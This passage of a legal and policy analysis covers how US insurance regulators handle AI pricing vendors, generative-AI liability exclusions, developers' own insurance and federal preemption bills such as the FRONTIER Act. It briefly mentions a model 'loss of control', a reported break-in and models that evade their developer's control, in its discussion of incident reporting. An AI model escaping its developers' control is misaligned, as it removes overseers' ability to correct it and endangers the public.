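| Insurer | The rate filing, its tests of the score, the vendor contract and an explanation of the surcharge | Little, since its duties stay the same |
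| Vendor | What the insurer's contract or the state's filing rules make available | Documentation, test results and change logs on request, and a yearly attestation if it registers |
| Frontier developer | Records or testimony relevant to an examination, by subpoena | The same as the vendor, if its output counts as "data" |

The commissioner has plenty of power over the insurer. If the surcharge no longer matches the risk, it may be unfairly discriminatory. Depending on the state, the commissioner can then reject the rate, order a correction or fine the company. The insurer can't blame the vendor, because it should have noticed that thousands of roofs were suddenly rated as being in worse condition.

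The vendor can show the commissioner its statistical model, the instructions it gave the frontier model and the results of its own tests. If it had registered under the July draft, it would also have to report material modifications to its model. But only the information going into the model changed, so the vendor could argue that it had nothing to report. It also may not have known about the problem, unless its contract with the developer required notice of new versions.

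The insurer's contract may give it a right to audit the vendor, but the vendor cannot pass on access it does not have. A vendor that uses a frontier model on the developer's standard terms is unlikely to have any right to see the developer's training data or internal test results.

A subpoena could fill part of this gap. Many states follow a model examination law that lets the commissioner question any person about matters relevant to an examination of an insurer. If the developer is in another state, the commissioner may need a court there to enforce the demand, and the developer could object that its training data have little to do with one insurer's roof surcharges. Even a successful subpoena would produce only information, and the commissioner could not order the developer to restore the old model.

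For most insurance purposes, the commissioner doesn't need to. The vendor could run the old and new models on the same 1,000 roofs, compare the answers with inspectors' reports and find the solar panel error without knowing how the developer trained either version. The commissioner can press the insurer to arrange such a test, and in many states can reject rates that depend on the score until the insurer does so. These tests are less likely to catch a flaw that appears only in rare conditions.

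A better reason for regulators to want direct access to vendors is that many insurers may depend on the same model. If 40 insurers used scores that relied on one model, examining each insurer separately would be a slow way to find a shared fault. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal bank regulators examine certain outside companies that perform services for banks. Insurance commissioners have no general equivalent power over technology suppliers.

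### Advisory organisations and hurricane models

States already regulate some companies that help set insurance prices but don't insure anyone. Advisory organisations, for example, collect claims data from many insurers, estimate what future claims will cost and write standard policy wording. The best known is Insurance Services Office, now part of the data company Verisk. Many states license these organisations and can examine them, partly because competing insurers that pool their data might otherwise use the arrangement to fix prices.

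A vendor whose score dozens of insurers use to set rates has a similar influence on the market. Whether it needs an advisory organisation licence depends on the state's definition. Some definitions cover only bodies that insurers own or belong to, which excludes an independent software company. Others are broader and may include a vendor that supplies rating information to insurers. The December draft treated licensed advisory organisations as already regulated and excluded them from its definition of a vendor.

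This resemblance does not extend to a frontier developer, which collects no claims data from insurers and recommends no rates. Even a broad definition of an advisory organisation would therefore fit it poorly.

Florida has a closer precedent for examining the model itself. Since the 1990s, a state commission of experts has reviewed vendors' computer models for estimating hurricane losses. Insurers that rely on such a model in a home insurance rate filing must use one the commission has accepted. Vendors submit their models because they want to sell in Florida, and the reviewers can inspect much technical material in confidence.

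This works because hurricane modelling companies, unlike frontier developers, get much of their income from insurers. If Florida demanded the same access to a general-purpose model, the developer could forbid customers from using it to price home insurance, and would lose very little income.

### What the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects

Insurance regulators have a defence against federal law that attorneys general usually lack. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters* (1944), the Supreme Court held that insurance sold across state lines is interstate commerce, which put much of the states' regulation in doubt. Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act the next year. Under the Act, a federal statute does not "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, unless the federal statute specifically relates to that business.

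This reverses the usual order of preemption. If Congress passed a law that displaced state AI rules in general terms without mentioning insurance, a state's insurance rules on AI could survive it. Congress can remove this protection by naming insurance in the statute. The Act also largely frees state insurance laws from the limits that courts infer from the Commerce Clause, but it does not exempt states from the First Amendment.

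A state that wants this protection has to show that its rule regulates the "business of insurance". In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court considered three questions about a practice:

1. Does it transfer or spread a policyholder's risk?
2. Is it an integral part of the relationship between the insurer and the policyholder?
3. Is it limited to companies within the insurance industry?

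No single factor decides whether a practice is part of the business of insurance. In *Pireno*, a health insurer used a committee of chiropractors to judge whether certain treatments and fees were reasonable. The Court held that this was not the business of insurance, partly because it involved people outside the industry. A software vendor that advises an insurer on claims looks similar to those chiropractors, so rules for vendors may not count as regulating the business of insurance.

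But *Pireno* was an antitrust case about a company's conduct. The test is more favourable to states when a court is deciding whether a federal law overrides a state one. In *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Court asked whether the state law had the aim of "adjusting, managing, or controlling the business of insurance". The case concerned an Ohio statute that set the order in which a failed insurer paid its creditors, and that conflicted with a federal law. The Court upheld the statute to the extent that it protected policyholders, but not where it only favoured other creditors.

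A court would probably divide vendor rules in a similar way. A rule barring insurers from pricing policies with a model the state hasn't reviewed would pass, because setting rates is central to the insurance business. A rule requiring the vendor to document that model would probably pass too, since its purpose is to control rates, although the vendor could cite *Pireno* and argue that vendors belong to another industry. A rule requiring a frontier developer to prove that its general-purpose model is safe before training a larger one would fail, even if it were written into the insurance code, because its connection with policyholders is too remote.

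The Act protects laws that a state has enacted, so it does not protect a framework that exists only as an NAIC document. A state would be wise to put its vendor rules in a statute or formal regulation rather than rely on a bulletin.

### Whether a general-purpose developer is covered

The bulletin and the Colorado and New York rules do not apply to a company merely because it trained a model that an insurer uses. The two vendor drafts would change this in different ways. The July draft is narrower but may cover companies further up the supply chain.

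The December draft defined a third party as an organisation that "engages with an insurer" to provide data, models or their output for one of the listed functions. A frontier developer that sold its model directly to an insurer for handling claims would have met this definition and had to register. This case is realistic, since Imsirovic described summaries for claims adjusters as one of insurers' uses of AI. A developer that sold only to the vendor of the roof score would have fallen outside the definition, because it had no dealings with the insurer.

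The July draft does not cover claims. Its definition of a pricing model also excludes general-purpose models, because it covers only models built to develop insurance rates. But the draft defines pricing *data* broadly enough to include "output from other models supplied by third-parties", and a data vendor can supply either insurers or unlicensed companies. The roof descriptions in the example are output from another company's model and go into a pricing model, so on a literal reading the frontier developer is a data vendor.

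The developer could argue, with good reason, that the drafters more likely meant products made for insurers, such as a hurricane loss estimate that feeds into another company's pricing model. The vendor wrote the instructions that produced the roof descriptions, and the developer may never have known that anyone was using them to price insurance. The developer could not honestly attest that its output complied with insurance law in every state. Regulators who want to include developers would do better to name them and ask for something they can provide, such as notice before a new version replaces an old one.

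Some in the industry think the general-purpose model is the wrong target for regulation. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft told the NAIC's committee in August that large language models in insurance are distinguished by how companies use them, not by which provider they come from. Microsoft sells AI, so this view serves its interests, but the roof example supports it where prices are concerned, because the insurer and the vendor could have caught the error themselves.

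A developer that accepted every duty in the July draft would still be accountable only for its model's effect on home, car and similar insurance. A commissioner could not use the framework to ask whether the model might attack another company's network, or to delay the model's release. At most, the state could stop insurers from using the model's output to price and underwrite those policies.

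## AI exclusions in liability insurance: review of policies and rates

Commissioners also review the policies that insurers sell to other businesses. In 2026 they have often had to decide whether an insurer may stop covering harm caused by AI.

Businesses buy liability insurance to cover legal fees and damages if they are sued. Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, so insurers treated claims involving AI like any others. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) compares this "silent AI" with hacking losses twenty years ago. Insurers had also never priced hacking losses, so they excluded them from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

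### What the exclusions remove

The standard wording for AI exclusions comes from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose forms underlie roughly 82 percent of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. ISO filed its generative AI exclusions in many states with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026, PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported. Each insurer decides whether to add them to a policy. There are three exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The table compares them with a much broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley.

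| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
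| Berkley "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Any claim based on the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone |

ISO defines generative AI as a model trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. This clearly covers chatbots, but other systems are harder to classify. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves a whole production run of defective goods. The system doesn't generate text or images, but an insurer could argue that each verdict is a "response". The words "arising out of" add to the uncertainty, because courts in many states require only a loose causal link. If an engineer asks a chatbot for a figure, checks it badly and uses it in a design, the insurer and policyholder could argue for years about whether the resulting injury arose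 out of AI or the engineer's mistake.

Under Berkley's AI exclusion, a defendant may lose its coverage if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes the exclusion as the first "absolute" one for AI. Lawyers for policyholders warn that exclusions this broad could make some policies nearly worthless, according to PYMNTS. Some in the industry also want narrower exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

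### What a commissioner can do with a filing

In states that require prior approval of policy wording and prices, many statutes treat a filing as approved if the commissioner does not act within a set period, such as 30 days. Under the alternative, file-and-use, the commissioner can still disapprove a form after the insurer has started using it. A state may use one system for home insurance and the other for commercial policies.

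The commissioner needs a legal ground to refuse policy wording, usually that it is misleading or contrary to public policy. Florida's insurance code, for example, lists exceptions that "deceptively affect the risk purported to be assumed" as a ground for refusal. A clearly written AI exclusion is not deceptive just because customers dislike it. The case for refusal is stronger when the exclusion removes most of the coverage the customer thought it was buying, as it might in a professional liability policy for a firm that advises clients on AI.

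Public policy matters most where the law requires insurance. A commissioner could reasonably reject an AI exclusion in a car policy, because it could leave people hit by a self-driving car without the coverage the legislature required. No similar law requires most businesses to carry insurance for harm caused by their chatbots.

Rates, by contrast, may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. If an insurer excludes AI claims and charges the same premium, the commissioner can ask whether the price is now excessive. The insurer will probably answer that it never charged for AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks, which supports that answer. The premium for a new AI policy may instead be inadequate to pay the claims if it is based on little more than a guess.

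An insurer's statements to the commissioner can also affect coverage disputes years later. In *Morton International v. General Accident* (1993), New Jersey's supreme court refused to enforce a pollution exclusion fully as written because the industry had played down its effect when seeking approval. Most courts elsewhere have not gone that far. But a commissioner can still create a record for policyholders to use by asking an insurer to explain in writing how an AI exclusion applies to, for example, a spelling checker.

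When a regulator refuses an exclusion, the insurer does not normally have to keep selling the policy. It can raise the price, decline customers that use AI heavily, or leave the market.

### How states have responded

The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests for AI exclusions from subsidiaries of large insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI over injuries to residents, while the state's insurance regulator is allowing insurers to exclude some injuries of that kind from coverage.

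A second count shows a lower approval rate but hardly more refusals. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, reports figures from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings. Insuraviews reviewed more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April. It found that regulators had approved just over 41 percent of generative AI exclusions and disapproved less than 1 percent. The two counts cover different filings, and many in the second may still have been pending.

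A few regulators have refused to approve AI exclusions, though Big "I" does not identify the states. They objected that the wording was too broad, defined generative AI badly or not at all, removed the insurer's duty to defend the customer in court, or conflicted with new state AI laws. The disapproval rate probably understates the resistance, because insurers often respond to objections by rewriting or withdrawing a form before the state formally rejects it.

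After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators in most states also accepted terrorism exclusions, but New York and California refused. Congress then went further than any state commissioner could have. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 voided the exclusions already in force, required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised federal money for the largest losses.

Insurers may also leave an approved exclusion unused. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI were likely to increase. But AIG has also said it has no plans to use its exclusion. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

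Most businesses that use AI probably still have some cover for now, which makes one influential account of the exclusions look premature. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States and says it regulates "by withdrawal". That could become true as policies come up for renewal, because more than 60 insurers have filed AI exclusions this year.

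### An example: a shop's chatbot

Suppose a hardware shop runs a customer service chatbot on a frontier developer's model. The chatbot tells a customer that she can safely mix two cleaning products, and the fumes damage her lungs. She sues the shop, which settles for $2 million after spending $400,000 on lawyers.

The shop has a general liability policy with a $3 million limit, a $25,000 deductible and separate cover for legal costs. It paid the developer $60,000 in fees over the past year. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. In the table, the developer pays the maximum under such terms, $60,000. All the dollar figures are hypothetical.

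| Who bears the $2.4 million | No exclusion | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 47, if the shop has only $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $2,315,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Shop | $25,000 | $2,340,000 | $900,000 |
| Developer | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Injured customer | $0 | $0 | $1,440,000 |

A commissioner who refused the exclusion would protect the shop and the customer. The developer would pay the same $60,000 either way.

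The customer could also sue the developer, because she never agreed to the limit in the developer's contract with the shop. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty or that the model was a defective product, and the developer would blame the shop for how it set up the chatbot. The shop could demand a better contract next year, but CSIS found that even very large customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few companies sell frontier models.

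### Why the review seldom reaches frontier developers

State review of rates and forms largely doesn't apply to a frontier developer's own insurance. Insurers licensed in a state rarely want to cover such a large and unfamiliar risk, so brokers usually turn to the surplus lines market, where insurers can write their own terms. Many states also exempt policies for large commercial customers from some or all of the filing rules, even when a licensed insurer sells them. Legislatures assumed that these customers have lawyers and brokers to read the wording for them. That assumption is reasonable for OpenAI, but OpenAI's ability to review its own policy doesn't protect people whom its products might injure.

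The federal Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act of 2010 narrows the states' role further by allowing only the policyholder's home state to regulate a surplus lines placement. For a company headquartered in San Francisco, the home state is normally California. Florida or New York could not set conditions on the purchase just because the company has millions of users there.

A developer can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary it owns and funds to cover its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, according to CSIS, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks. The state that licenses a captive checks that it can pay its claims, but has little reason to review the policy wording because the buyer and seller belong to the same group. The state could make better safety practices a condition of the licence, but dozens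 of states compete for this business and the developer could take it elsewhere.

Finally, a developer can simply go without insurance and pay claims from its own money.

### What is known about developers' own cover

AI developers publish little about their insurance. The best-known figure is from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Meta's August settlement with the states, at its reported maximum of $18 billion, would be 60 times that amount.

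In the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering, Anthropic warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company doubted whether even the whole insurance industry had the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. This warning matches what brokers say, although companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a registration statement because investors can sue over an omission.

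Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which CSIS says the company is paying from its own funds. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says only that insurance did not cover the full amount, so insurers may have paid part of it. Anthropic's IPO filing also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance and uncapped promises to reimburse others for certain losses.

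*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. A developer with that much cash can afford to keep the risk itself, and may prefer that to paying a premium.

California's insurance code bars insurers from covering penalties and restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's unfair competition law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under that law in November, so the company would have to pay any penalties or restitution itself.

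### Whether insurers could make developers safer

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful companies less, inspect companies before covering them, and require safeguards as a condition of payment. Fire insurers founded the association that still drafts many American fire safety codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. CSIS argues that insurance could do the same for AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, also urges insurers to reward good practice instead of excluding AI.

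Insurers have begun assessing AI risks before covering them, but on a small scale and mostly for businesses that use AI. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Before offering coverage, Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI. PYMNTS reports that specialist AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, far less than a frontier developer would need.

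An insurer might ask a developer for an outside test of each new model, a well-isolated environment for hacking experiments and prompt notice of any escape. Unlike an attorney general, the insurer could set these conditions without proving a violation of any law, and could apply them by contract to a model that the developer never releases. But the insurer would care only about losses it might have to pay for, and a developer that disliked the conditions could cancel the policy.

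The insurer would also have to know which safeguards work, and it has little experience to go on. CSIS cites AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada owed over a chatbot's mistake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An average of such claims is almost useless for predicting the cost of the next one. The Geneva Association, an industry think tank, assessed generative AI in October 2025 against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three outright.

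Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Insurers collect premiums from many customers and rely on only a few having a claim in any year. If a fault in a widely used model cost 10,000 businesses $1 million each, the losses would total $10 billion, and most of the customers in the pool could claim at the same time.

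The price of a policy is also a poor guide to the risk of the worst accidents. An insurer that sells $300 million of cover loses the same amount whether the damage is $300 million or $300 billion, so it has no financial reason to charge for the difference or to pay for safeguards that matter only in the larger disaster. The developer has a similarly weak incentive, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Insurance therefore seems better suited to preventing frequent, moderate harms than to preventing the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most.

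CSIS is not entirely consistent about how well insurers improved cybersecurity. It credits them with deciding what corporate security looked like in practice, but also says the market developed without the means to verify customers' claims, so insurers priced risk without making customers reduce it. The second account is a warning for AI, because a questionnaire about model safety would do little good if nobody checked the answers.

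### Compulsory cover and a public backstop

A commissioner cannot order a developer to buy insurance unless a statute requires it. The power to review policies applies to insurers, and no general insurance law requires a technology company to buy coverage. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to buy it.

Legislatures can require developers to buy liability insurance, as Massachusetts did for car owners in 1927. From January, New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the department that regulates insurers, and the legislature could add proof of insurance to that statement. The department might already be able to make developers report how much insurance they hold, under its power to demand more information for safety and transparency, but this would not require them to buy any.

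Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear plants must. The US nuclear scheme, which dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, now requires each operator to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would decide what further help to give.

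CSIS objects that the nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one federal regulator, whereas thousands of businesses use AI models for different purposes. This is a good objection to insuring all uses of AI in the same way, but it has less force against a scheme for frontier developers, since there are far fewer than a hundred of them. A shared pool might also give these developers a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' accidents.

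CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses but phase it in. It puts a national database of AI incidents first, because its other proposals depend on the data. It also calls for a working group of federal and state insurance officials, and for licensed organisations to verify companies' safeguards. Congress would be wise to have that verification working before any backstop begins. If the government promised to pay for disasters before anyone could check developers' safeguards, developers would have less reason to be careful.

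A state that made liability insurance compulsory for AI developers would have trouble setting the required amount. Requiring more than insurers sell would in effect ban development, but the coverage available would pay for only a small fraction of the possible damage. The law would also have to address companies rich enough to insure themselves. Car insurance laws often let owners of large fleets prove that they can pay claims from their own funds. If an AI law allowed this too, Anthropic could prove that it has the money, and no underwriter would inspect its models. To get that inspection, the legislature would have to require an outside insurer for at least part of the risk, or require the safety audit directly.

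## Federal attempts to block state action on AI

As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. SB 53 already binds developers, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, and the suits against OpenAI can go ahead unless a judge accepts one of the narrower federal defences. But President Donald Trump has ordered federal agencies to resist state AI laws, and some members of Congress want to override part of them.

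### What the executive order tells agencies to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025). The full text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives instructions to four agencies:

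- The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold part of a $42 billion broadband programme from states that have them.
- The FTC must explain when its own ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
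- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

The order also calls for White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill is supposed to leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety and on a state government's own use of AI. This exception applies only to the proposed bill, so it does not stop the task force from challenging a child safety law.

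The order targets "State AI laws", which most naturally means statutes and rules written about AI. That reading excludes a 1970s UDAP act, charity law and medical licensing law. Among the state laws that apply to frontier developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets.

### Why the order does not override state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but it does not mention presidential orders. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with a ruling by an international court. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave the president power to displace the state's rules. An order can tell federal employees what to do, but a developer that ignored SB 53 because of Trump's order would still owe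 California the penalty.

The agencies therefore need their own legal authority. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* that the initiative would face legal hurdles, and each of the four instructions faces a different one.

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law greatly weakened the task force's argument about interstate commerce. Its argument about existing federal regulations has little support because few of them cover training or releasing AI models. A First Amendment claim looks more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53's requirement to publish safety frameworks is similar. California would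 answer that SB 53 requires facts about how a company tests its own product, which is closer to an ordinary safety disclosure than to an opinion on a controversial subject.

The Justice Department may have to wait for a developer to sue before it can argue that a state AI law violates the developer's constitutional rights. The United States can sue a state to protect federal law, but in *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980) a federal appeals court refused to let it sue a city over violations of other people's constitutional rights when no statute allowed the suit. Supporting a developer's own lawsuit is therefore safer for the department.

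Whether the funding threat is lawful depends on what Congress said when it created the broadband programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies, because Congress had not authorised that condition. A state could make the same argument about the broadband money. The threat may work anyway, since a legislature counting on the money may drop an AI bill rather than spend two years in court.

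An FTC statement on preemption would carry limited weight. The Food and Drug Administration once declared, in the introduction to a regulation, that federal law blocked certain state lawsuits over drug labels. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and upheld an injured patient's award. The FTC's statute also does not expressly displace state consumer law, and attorneys general have enforced their UDAP acts alongside it for half a century.

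The FTC theory would not help OpenAI much in any case. The states mostly accuse the company of making false statements, and nobody argues that federal law protects those. A demand that ChatGPT withhold accurate facts about weapons is closer to what the theory covers, which is forcing a model to alter truthful outputs, but the First Amendment is a better defence against that demand.

The instruction to the FCC could weaken SB 53 more than the other three, because a valid federal disclosure rule can preempt a state one. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, so a court would probably want a clearer statute before letting the agency decide what a developer must publish about loss of control.

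### What federal agencies have done

In Minnesota, the Justice Department has taken the cautious route of supporting a lawsuit by xAI. The state's "nudification" law, which took effect in August 2026, bars anyone who controls a website, app or software from letting users sexually alter images with AI. Penalties can reach $500,000, and a company can be liable even if it did not know what a user had made. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment.

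The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). This lets the government give a court its views without joining the case. The department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law. Judge Donovan Frank heard arguments the next day and said he would rule soon.

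Neither argument amounts to preemption by itself. States may generally go further than federal law unless Congress has said otherwise or the two conflict, and only Congress can turn a policy concern about an industry's growth into a rule. xAI's free speech claim is a more serious threat to the statute, but a win on that claim would not directly affect Virginia's and Oregon's suits over Grok, which rest on ordinary consumer law.

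In July the administration also made a proposal against state AI laws it considers ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavouring certain people. Colorado had already repealed the law, which the executive order had criticised for pushing models towards false results. That criticism concerns fairness rules for businesses that build and use AI to make decisions, and has little to do with catastrophic risk or children's safety.

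### The June draft of the Great American AI Act

Congress, unlike the president, can block state action on AI. Its first serious attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a narrower approach on 4 June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes it as a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models." The draft's own wording, in section 121, covers state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

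The word "specifically" keeps the draft from preempting a statute that applies to every business. The draft's savings clause expressly preserves such generally applicable state laws, along with common-law remedies, powers that the act itself gives to states, and rules on the deployment, distribution, offering or use of AI.

A document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), lists the laws the draft would displace, which are California's law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It also says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which seems to mean displacing them too.

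In exchange, the states would have gained a role in enforcing the federal rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports and could seek injunctions. Fines would have reached $1 million a day.

Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The proposal remained a discussion draft. In July its six sponsors put a revised version of the frontier safety provisions into a separate bill.

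### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the main bill before Congress that would block state action on AI. It defines its ban on state rules by subject rather than by the term "development". Under section 9, states could not impose "new substantive obligations on AI developers" concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the source of that quotation, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The summary mentions no end date for the ban.

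The bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. If the word "new" is read literally, the bill might also spare SB 53, which was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill. The sponsors clearly mean to displace SB 53, so Congress should say so in the text.

The federal duties that would replace the state ones are stronger in several ways. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, which helps explain why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "Loss of control of such model" with no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under it.

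| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, over three years |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can sue for penalties | California's attorney general | The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in |
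| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce |

A developer that published its framework 30 days late would risk a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53 and up to $30 million under the bill. Arizona's attorney general, who currently has no frontier AI law to enforce, could bring a case under the bill.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible.

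Other parts of the bill besides section 9 would also disadvantage the states. The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. These organisations would be immune from almost all claims for losses if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A state therefore could not recover its residents' losses from a verification organisation that had been merely careless.

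Developers would not have to publish their federal frameworks until at least a year after the bill became law. If the ban on state rules took effect sooner, neither the state nor the federal duties would apply in the meantime.

The House received the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and referred it to two committees, but had taken no further action by September (LegiScan, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers of both parties more willing to regulate AI development that month, but expected no quick result. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if it has not passed the bill by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

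### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the bill, the federal government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours.

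The draft would also override some state AI laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic conceded that the override clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft's effect on particular state laws therefore depends on wording that may change.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The second claim is plausible if the bill combines a high threshold for federal action with broad preemption, because a state judge might then lose the power to act on a danger that the federal government could not yet address.

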